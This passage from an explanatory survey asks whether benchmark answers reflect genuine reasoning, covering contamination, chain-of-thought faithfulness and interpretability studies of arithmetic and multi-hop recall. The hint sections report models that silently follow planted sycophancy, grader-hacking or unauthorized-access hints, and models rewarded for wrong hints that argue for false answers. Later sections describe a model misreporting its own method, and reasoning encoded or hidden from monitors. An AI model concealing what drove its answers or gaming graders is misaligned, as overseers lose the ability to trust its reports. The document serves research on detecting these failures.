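One of their examples combines a trace with an altered item, which together are more convincing than either alone. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, chose the car engine, saying that everything else belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, an error that could have been predicted from its stated reason.

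Filtering items with one model doesn't protect a benchmark against a stronger one. The format of the options matters more. Ovcharov found no such problem in LEXam, another law benchmark, whose options refer back to statements in the question (e.g. "i and iii"). Showing the options later can also help. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025), which covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks, found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance as long as models finished reasoning before they saw the options. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, has a model answer from the options alone and then guess the missing question. A judge model decides whether the guess is close enough, which helps separate items with shallow cues from items whose options reveal the question.

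### Memorized items

A model that has seen a benchmark during training may be able to recite it. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a math problem and compared their continuations with the real ending. One problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From those words alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question about divisors.

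Given the first 60% of each problem, a math-trained version of Qwen reproduced the rest word for word on 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama did so on 3.8%. Qwen could simply be better at predicting how math problems continue, so the researchers ran the same test on newer problems. Qwen completed 20% of the problems exactly on the 2024 AIME, an American high school competition. It completed none on the 2025 AIME, which took place after the model's release, and none of the 100 problems in a benchmark from May 2025. Each AIME has only 30 problems, but the results together make it very likely that Qwen had trained on MATH-500.

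It is less clear how Qwen answers MATH-500 items when it sees them in full. Given only 60% of a problem, it answered correctly 53.6% of the time, almost as often as it completed the text exactly. But results from partial problems can't show whether a model remembered the answer or remembered only the question, wrote it out and then solved it.

Researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues reproduced this, then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorized answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more than novelty, so the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations.

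A model that fails a completion test may still have seen the item in paraphrase or translation, or it may decline to recite. In November 2026 Ovcharov hid one wrong option from each of several hundred judicial exam items and asked models to reproduce it. Examiners invent the wrong options, so nobody could derive their wording from the law. GPT-4o refused 81% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests that they had seen some of the exam. Neither model was more likely to answer from the options alone on the items it could recite, but they recited so few that a difference of ten points in either direction remains possible.

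### Familiar wording

Even if a model has never seen an item, it may rely on the item's wording to answer it. If a problem resembles a common type, the model could apply the usual procedure without checking that it fits. Researchers can test for this by changing a detail that doesn't affect the solution, such as a name, or by adding an irrelevant sentence.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models repeatedly on two versions of each of 60 graduate microeconomics problems. The second version added a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't change the answer or the method. On average, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models without a reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance.

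Akimitsu's results show that irrelevant text can make models fail on problems they would otherwise solve. They don't really support Akimitsu's argument that the red herring separates recall of a familiar pattern from working out an answer. Because the problems are unpublished and each model faces both versions, contamination has little effect on the comparison, as Akimitsu points out, but for the same reason the comparison can't measure recall. When Akimitsu had models explain their answers, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9% with the red herring, while the share whose answer followed from the stated reasoning hardly changed. We would expect this if the red herring led models to misread the problem and then reason carefully about the wrong thing, as a student might.

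The red herring may also just make the problems harder. The models rated the versions with it as slightly easier, but their ratings poorly predicted which problems they would get right. A better check would be to give both versions to economics students, as McCoy and colleagues gave HANS to online workers and linguists. If the students' scores also fell by 12 points, the models' drop would be weak evidence that they solve these problems in an unintended way.

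## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached the answer?

Altered items can't show how a model answered the original item. A chain of thought looks like more promising evidence, because the model writes it while producing the scored answer. Its value depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

A model's written reasoning can convince a reader without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model asked for the sum from 1 to 100 writes that the numbers form 50 pairs that each add up to 101, and answers 5,050. Each step is correct, and a teacher would find the explanation plausible. But the model may have retrieved 5,050 using only the question, and added the argument because worked solutions in its training data usually contain one. Reasoning can also be faithful but wrong, as it would be if another model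 wrote that there are 49 pairs and answered 4,949 because of that miscount.

When a user asks a model afterward how it reached an answer, the model's explanation is weaker evidence, just as people's retrospective reports are. Models have even wrongly described how they added two numbers.

Written reasoning can be unfaithful because it omits something that influenced the answer, or because it includes steps that the answer did not depend on. Researchers test for omissions by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They test for unnecessary steps by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes. These tests may disagree. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data.

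### Planting a hint

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to another option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some of their prompts, the position of the right answer followed a pattern across the example questions, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. According to Young's summary, these cues systematically influenced the models' answers to a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the cues never appeared in the explanations.

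Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used six types of hint. If the hint points to option C, they look like this:

| Hint | What the researchers add to the question |
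|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A remark that the user, or a Stanford professor, thinks the answer is C |
| Consistency | An earlier reply in which the model seems to have answered C already |
| Visual pattern | Ten example questions with a black square beside the answer, then a square beside C |
| Metadata | Invented data about the question that lists C as the answer |
| Grader hacking | Code that looks like the scoring program and accepts only C |
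| Unethical information | A statement that the model has gained unauthorized access and that the answer is C |

According to Anthropic, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 did so in 39%. For a more worrying class of hints, which includes unauthorized access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful explanations were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

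Models also switch answers by chance, and the published scores correct for this. Suppose that a model has four options per question and that, once the hints are in place, it switches to the hinted option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 10. If chance switches fall evenly on the options, about 5 of the 30 would have happened anyway, and the hint caused about 25. In general, let s be the number of switches to the hinted option, o the number of switches to other options, n the number of options, and m the number of switches to the hinted option where the reasoning mentions the hint. The corrected score is then

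m / (s − o / (n − 2)).

If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 cases, the raw score is 33% and the corrected score is 10/25, or 40%.

Chen and colleagues hoped that training on harder problems would make a model's chain of thought more faithful, because a chain of thought that the model relies on more might also reveal more of its reasoning. They trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems and rewarded correct final answers. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

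In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts. In most test settings, though, they mentioned the hint in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, and they often argued for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the hint for a question about what increases cancer risk pointed to fish, and the model argued at length that fish increases the risk.

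This is a problem for using traces to check benchmark scores. A model that learns a shortcut while developers reward it for correct answers may later use that shortcut on a benchmark without mentioning it in the trace. But the experiment deliberately rewarded one shortcut, so it can't show how often ordinary training has this result.

### How well the numbers hold up

Young ran the test with the same six hint types on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the rate at which models acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The low figures in the Anthropic study therefore don't describe reasoning models in general. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than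 its size did.

Results also depend on how acknowledgments are counted. Young reports that three automatic ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers fell as low as a Cohen's kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance. Ambiguous cases may explain some of the disagreement. For example, if a model writes that the user thinks the answer is C and then argues for C on its merits, its response could reasonably be classified either way.

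A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final replies. Young takes this to suggest that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their replies. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a keyword shows only that the text mentions the hint, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning. Still, a tester who stores only the final replies will lose most of these mentions.

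A larger replication in 2026 covered thirty models: ten Claude, ten GPT, four Gemini and six open-weight. Anthropic had written in its documentation that recent Claude models hardly used such hints any more, which would have made the test pointless. The replication found that recent Claude models still used the hints, though less often than older models, especially when the hint was wrong.

It also scored right and wrong hints separately. In all thirty models, the reasoning acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of about 34 percentage points. A model that follows a right hint gains a mark it may not deserve, so the traces are least informative about the cases that inflate a benchmark score.

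A right hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on another try without any hint. This explains part of the gap. To account for it, the researchers ran the questions without hints five times in total and dropped the ones that the model solved at least once, about 41% of them. The median gap fell to 19 points.

The scoring rule may also have widened the gap. Reasoning counted as faithful only if it mentioned the hint and depended on it. A model can mention a right hint and then solve the problem properly, which makes it hard to tell whether its reasoning depended on the hint. When the researchers counted mentions alone, the median gap was about 21 points. The two corrections were made separately, and combining them might shrink the gap further. The figures for right hints also rest on few questions (between 11 and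 83 per model on GPQA), because strong models get few wrong to begin with.

Even so, a gap in the same direction in thirty models is hard to dismiss. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that points the same way. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model may discuss wrong hints more often because they conflict with what it works out.

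In the replication, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and its reasoning looked far more faithful. Running part of the test through a second hosting service gave the same results within noise, so the service probably did not cause the difference in hint-following.

The difference in faithfulness may come from the judge model. The researchers mainly used Claude Opus 4.8. When they used Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, to judge the same transcripts, measured faithfulness was much lower and close to the published number. The judges disagreed, for example, on a transcript about an 87-year-old patient who is mentally competent and refuses insulin. R1 wrote that respecting her refusal seemed the straightforward choice, but its final answer was that the doctors should seek a court-appointed guardian, the option indicated by planted grading code.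 Opus 4.8 counted the reasoning as faithful and Claude 3 Opus did not. Nobody had labeled the transcripts by hand, so the replication can't show which judge was better. Chen and colleagues also had not published their judge's exact instructions.

The test shows that reasoning models often leave out of their written reasoning something that changed their answer, but it doesn't establish a rate that applies to other models or judges, and certainly not to benchmarks without planted hints.

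### Changing what the model wrote

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on the part that changed. According to Young, how much the reasoning mattered varied substantially between tasks, so a model has no single level of faithfulness across tasks.

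When researchers edit a model's free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what answer should follow. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing tasks where the intermediate steps fully determine the answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false entries that carry different weights, then gives a total. If the researchers flip an entry, the total should change by that entry's weight.

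The study tested 12 models on four benchmarks and computed two scores. The first is the share of cases where the model's answer matches its own steps. The second counts only the cases where the answer also matches after the edit. On three of the four benchmarks, the second score was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average.

The largest gap appeared in a test where models trace the variables in a short computer program and then predict its output. The answers of Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, matched its own trace in 74% of cases, but matched both before and after the trace was edited in only 16%. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the output directly and ignore the altered trace. Ignoring a trace that contains an error is arguably sensible, but it also means the original match was weak evidence that the answer came from the trace.

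If the steps in a benchmark trace lead to the answer, that shows only that the two are consistent. Some of the failures had a simpler cause, since a model may rely on a checklist but add up the points wrongly. When the researchers gave models a tool that computed the answer from the steps, most of the fragility disappeared. They had switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so the results may not apply to models that write long chains of thought.

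### Changing the values inside the network

A model can read any edit made to its written reasoning. If its answer then changes, it may have followed the altered line without having relied on the original. Activation patching leaves the text unchanged. Researchers instead replace some of the model's internal values with those from another run and see whether the answer changes.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used this method on chains of made-up facts. Suppose the prompt says that the guard of Dax is Wug, the rival of Wug is Fep, and the rival of Tov is Zib. Asked for the rival of the guard of Dax, the model writes "Wug" as step 1 and "Fep" as step 2, then answers "Fep". The experiment goes like this:

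1. The researchers change one fact, so that the guard of Dax is Tov, and run the model again. It now writes "Tov" as step 1.
2. They save the values that one layer of the network produces while it processes "Tov".
3. They return to the original prompt, let the model write "Wug", and put the saved values in place of the ones for "Wug" at that layer.
4. They let the model continue. The text still contains "Wug", but if the model uses what it stored at that step, it should answer "Zib".

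The researchers know what answer to expect, so they can distinguish a step that carries its content forward from a patch that only confuses the model. They built 250 problems with two to six lookups each and kept the runs where the model answered correctly in the required format. This left 224 runs for Qwen3-4B, a small model with about 4 billion parameters.

Patching at the eighth of the network's 36 layers changed the answer to the predicted one in 76.9% of 851 attempts. Patching the same values into a random position did so in only 11.3%. By layer 20 the effect had disappeared, probably because the model had already taken the information it needed from earlier layers.

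Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the text of the same steps, and the answer changed as predicted in 88.2% of cases. In the matched comparison, 111 steps passed only the text test and 14 passed only the patching test, a difference of (111 − 14) / 851, or 11.4 percentage points. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. The gap was largest, at 20.2 points, on the easiest problems.

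Patching may account for some of this gap. When the researchers patched the relevant fact in the prompt, which the model certainly needed, the answer changed as predicted only 83% of the time. A patch at layer 8 also leaves traces of "Wug" in the layers below, and the model can still use them. The true share of steps that mattered could therefore be higher than 76.9%.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, did worse, with 54.8% of its steps passing the patching test at its best middle layer. The share fell from 68.4% on problems with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six. All of these runs ended in correct answers, so correct answers and tidy steps were poor evidence that this model had used every step as written.

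Both models are very small by current standards, and the task is artificial. The prompt told the models to write down every intermediate result, and looking up facts is simpler than proving a theorem. Patching requires access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers can't use it on models that companies offer only through their own services.

A reasoning step can pass the patching test and still omit something that affected the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what happens inside five models when they answer directly and when they write out their reasoning first. The comparison used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal values into features that researchers can often describe in words. Removing the features common to both runs usually lowered the probability of the answer, so those features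 mattered. In a case study, some features that mattered didn't appear in the written reasoning.

### When a model has to write to solve the problem

In the planted-hint test, a model can very easily leave its use of the hint out of its written reasoning, because the hint supplies the answer and the model can copy the letter without working anything out. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't hard enough to require a chain of thought, and suggests that on harder questions a model may be unable to avoid mentioning its true reasoning.

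The argument depends on there being a limit to what a model can do in one forward pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, calls this limit depth. To do work that goes far beyond it, a model has to use the text it writes.

This is a good argument, and others have made related ones. According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought (CoT) can be informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the internal computation perfectly. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, made a similar point in the title of a 2025 post, "CoT may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'".

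Testers can check whether written reasoning helps a model answer a particular item by making the model answer at once. If it fails twenty times without writing and succeeds nearly every time with it, the writing is helping it reach the answer. This doesn't prove that the words mean what they appear to mean. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in text that human readers could not interpret. But if changing an intermediate result in the reasoning also changes the answer in the expected way, a hidden code is a far-fetched explanation.

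The argument is much less reassuring about unintended routes. Recalling 5,050, picking the option that sounds most like a statute and copying a leaked answer are all short, and a model can do any of them without working through the problem. A model that has memorized the answer to a hard problem doesn't need to write out the steps, however long the official solution is, though a model new to the problem may have to. A trace is therefore much stronger evidence on a freshly written problem than on a famous one, even if both would take a person an hour. If a model also gets an item right when it writes no reasoning, the reasoning it writes on other attempts at that item proves little.

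### Models that need to write less

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model has lower perplexity, and that some changes to the architecture also help. A base model is a language model before developers train it for particular behavior, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

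Developers have a strong reason to lower perplexity, because it generally makes models better. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models. Models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too, so the correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity is the cause. This hardly matters for interpreting a benchmark, since the newer model needs less written reasoning whatever the cause.

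Recurrent depth, in which a network runs its values through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, is one architectural change that could have this effect. Hashim describes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI used this technique in its Astra model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny it but replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition math problems without written reasoning.

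Both could be right, because a better-trained network can do more with the same depth. Competition math is also where readers would most expect a model to need written working. Even if an earlier model needed written working to solve a problem, a newer one may not, so testers have to check each new model.

### Summaries instead of traces

Outsiders can't read the chain of thought of many leading models. The thirty-model replication had only summaries of the reasoning for all the GPT and Gemini models it tested, and for several recent Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the hint may have been missing from the reasoning itself or just left out of the summary. A summary can also omit an intermediate result that would show a real calculation.

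Comparisons between models are unreliable when researchers can read only summaries of some models' reasoning. In the replication, open-weight models were the most likely to mention the hints they followed, while the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. But the researchers read the open-weight models' full reasoning and only summaries of GPT-5.6's, so some of the difference in mentions may come from the summaries.

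Comparing right and wrong hints within one model is safer, because the model's reasoning is summarized the same way in both cases. Testers can also measure how often a cue moves a closed model to the credited option, even if they can't tell whether its full reasoning mentioned the cue.

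## What do studies of the network's internals show about how answers are computed?

A chain of thought can leave out what produced an answer, and outsiders often see only a summary of the chain. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can instead study the numbers the network computes while producing the answer.

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's internal values. To find out where a model works out 226 − 68, they record the values at every layer for thousands of subtraction problems and train a separate probe for each layer to predict the result. If the probes fail up to layer 15 and succeed from layer 16 on, the result becomes readable at about layer 16. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the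 values, as in activation patching.

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the next token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because they tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute is made of "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. The graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how strongly each raised or lowered the others. Because the graph describes the substitute, it provides only hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test these by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original.

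Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. They can suggest whether a model drew on text that contained the answer or on text that explained a method, but they don't show the steps the model took to compute it.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. When the model adds 36 and 59, it works along two paths at once:

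- Size: features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92, so the two paths together determine the answer. The last-digit path works like a lookup table. The model has memorized the sums of single digits, as many people have, but it doesn't carry digits.

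The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When the researchers traced the answer again within this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so the model's description was wrong. They suggest that it learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training text. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so it was not a chain of thought.

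The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, for example in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead of 1995. This is good evidence that the model has a general way of finding last digits and didn't just memorize a list of sums.

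### Many small rules, or trigonometry?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a less favorable conclusion about arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied four models of up to 70 billion parameters and reports mainly on Llama3-8B. To find which components matter for a problem such as 226 − 68, they used activation patching, replacing one component's activations at a time with those from another problem, such as 21 + 17. The components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. Probes could read the answer reliably only from layer 16 on, at the last position in the prompt. In those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough for arithmetic.

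Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and it raises the scores of all 31 numbers in that range. If a second neuron raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers below 165, only the correct answer, 158, would be raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule they had defined.

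They then switched off all the neurons matching one type of rule. Accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, more than on other problems. Other rules still supported the right answer, which is partly why accuracy didn't fall further. In Pythia-6.9B, they identified the rules that applied to each problem and switched off 25 of the matching neurons per layer, which reduced accuracy to almost zero.

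Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They found something that looks much more like an algorithm. When a model reads a number a between 0 and 99, they can approximate its internal values from just nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

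The first quantity grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that takes T steps to go around. On the T = 10 circle, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and on the T = 2 circle, all even numbers do. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalized helix.

They propose that the models add by combining angles, like turning the hand of a clock. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36°, so after removing full turns, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The sum is 540°, or 180° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. Their sum is 342°, the position of 95. The number 195 has the same position as 95, but the steadily growing quantity can distinguish them.

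The network has cosines and sines to work with, not angles, so it would need an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on a problem with a different first number and patched in values for the original one. Patching in the model's own values raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Values calculated from the helix formula raised it by up to 7.21, compared with only 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix for the sum a + b also described the values at the end of the prompt well. But the researchers couldn't find the step where the network multiplies cosines and sines, so their evidence that it uses trigonometry to compute the sum is much weaker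 than their evidence for how it represents the inputs and the result.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons rise and fall with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron that favors results ending in 8 has a period of 10, and one that favors results between 150 and 180 could be responding to an input with a longer period. Their paper mostly describes how the network represents numbers, while the other mostly describes the neurons that take those representations as input.

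Researchers still disagree about whether the models have a single procedure for addition. A perfect clock would give the right answer for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules could fail on some of them. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems and Pythia 77.2%, so neither has a perfect clock, but their errors could come from either an imprecise clock or a collection of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one of several methods the models use, and the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia. The lookup table in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits a collection of rules better. But attribution graphs are built from separate features, so they may split a smooth rotation into pieces that look like entries in a table.

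None of these studies found column addition with carrying. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people's methods rely on separating a number into digits, while the models they studied read a number such as 226 as a single token. Models that read one digit at a time may well work differently.

Benchmarks often put arithmetic into words, and a model that can solve 12 × 7 may fail on a word problem about twelve boxes of seven pens. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared bare sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. A small set of neurons mattered in all three formats. For calculations that a model got right in one format but wrong in another, copying these neurons' values from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including over 97% of those in addition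 and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the formats share one mechanism and that failures occur when it is in the wrong state.

The experiment copied values from layers where probes can already decode the answer, so it may have copied the answer itself. It therefore doesn't show that the model had almost solved the word problem. It is better evidence that the formats share the last stage of the calculation than that the model understood the story and then made a mistake.

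### Does a model work out the step in between?

Many benchmark items require combining facts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have seen Dallas, "capital" and Austin together so often that it answers without identifying the state.

Lindsey and colleagues found two routes from Dallas to Austin in the attribution graph. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", but the Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin". To test the route through Texas, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

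If the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, replacing its Texas features with California features would not have produced California's capital. The intermediate step therefore affects the answer, at least when researchers manipulate it this strongly. They sometimes had to boost the new features more, particularly when the replacement wasn't an American state. The experiment doesn't show how much the memorized link contributed to the original answer, or whether it would have been enough by itself.

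Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate steps on a much larger scale. They gave three LLaMA-2 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder, whom the researchers call the bridge entity because he connects the two facts.

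The researchers tested separately whether the model identifies the singer of "Superstition" and whether it uses that to answer the question about his mother. For the first step, they compared this prompt with one about the singer of "Thriller" and checked whether "Superstition" made the name Stevie Wonder easier to read from the model's internal values. For the second, they strengthened that internal signal and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother.

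| | Share of cases with the expected effect | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First step | about 70% | 50% |
| Second step | about 60% | 50% |
| Both steps | about 40% | 25% |

Any change in the right direction counted, however small, so the results don't establish that the models took the first step on 70% of prompts. The results also varied widely around the averages. For up to 23% of the 52 types of question, both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did clearly better on the first step but not on the second.

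Yang and colleagues read an internal value by finding which word the network would produce if it turned that value straight into output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer tool, the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how an internal value affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, to find the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. A tester could use such a tool to look for a representation of Stevie Wonder in a model that never writes his name.

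### Ruling out shortcuts

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that the model reasoned in two steps, because the combined fact may also appear in the training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024), a model separately learns facts such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". No document states where Russ's spouse was born, so the model can't have memorized the answer.

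Models often failed to combine such facts without a chain of thought, even when they succeeded with one. The researchers speculate that this happens because the model learns "Hay" in the first fact as an output, in a form it can't use to look up the second fact. Writing "Hay" down would solve this by making the name part of the input.

Invented facts may also be harder to combine than facts a model has met in many different texts. Ryan Greenblatt therefore wrote questions about real facts that people rarely combine. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The atomic number is 43, so the answer is the 1943 winner, George de Hevesy. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt reports how often models answered correctly without writing any reasoning:

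| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Greenblatt took several precautions against shortcuts. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The facts in a question are largely unrelated, so a text is unlikely to mention them together. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

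The scores for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more tokens to process before it replies. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-step questions and 18% on three-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service didn't return the text.

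These results make memorization an unlikely explanation for most of the correct answers. They don't show how the models combined the facts, because Greenblatt looked only at their answers. They also depend on the choice of facts, since Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt used better-known ones.

Small models seem to be a poor guide to how well large ones combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a problem that requires no outside knowledge. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, states that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asks for a birth year. No model reliably beat the one-third accuracy expected from guessing unless it wrote out the intermediate step. The largest model showed early signs of the ability, but mostly lost it when the prompt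 included 500 tokens of background text. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a similar problem, with all the facts in tables in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model combined two or three facts without error, and four facts correctly more than 75% of the time.

### Which training documents mattered?

Instead of looking for steps inside the network, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked which training documents had made an answer more likely. The direct way to find out would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare. That is far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with an influence function. For a document x,

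influence(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

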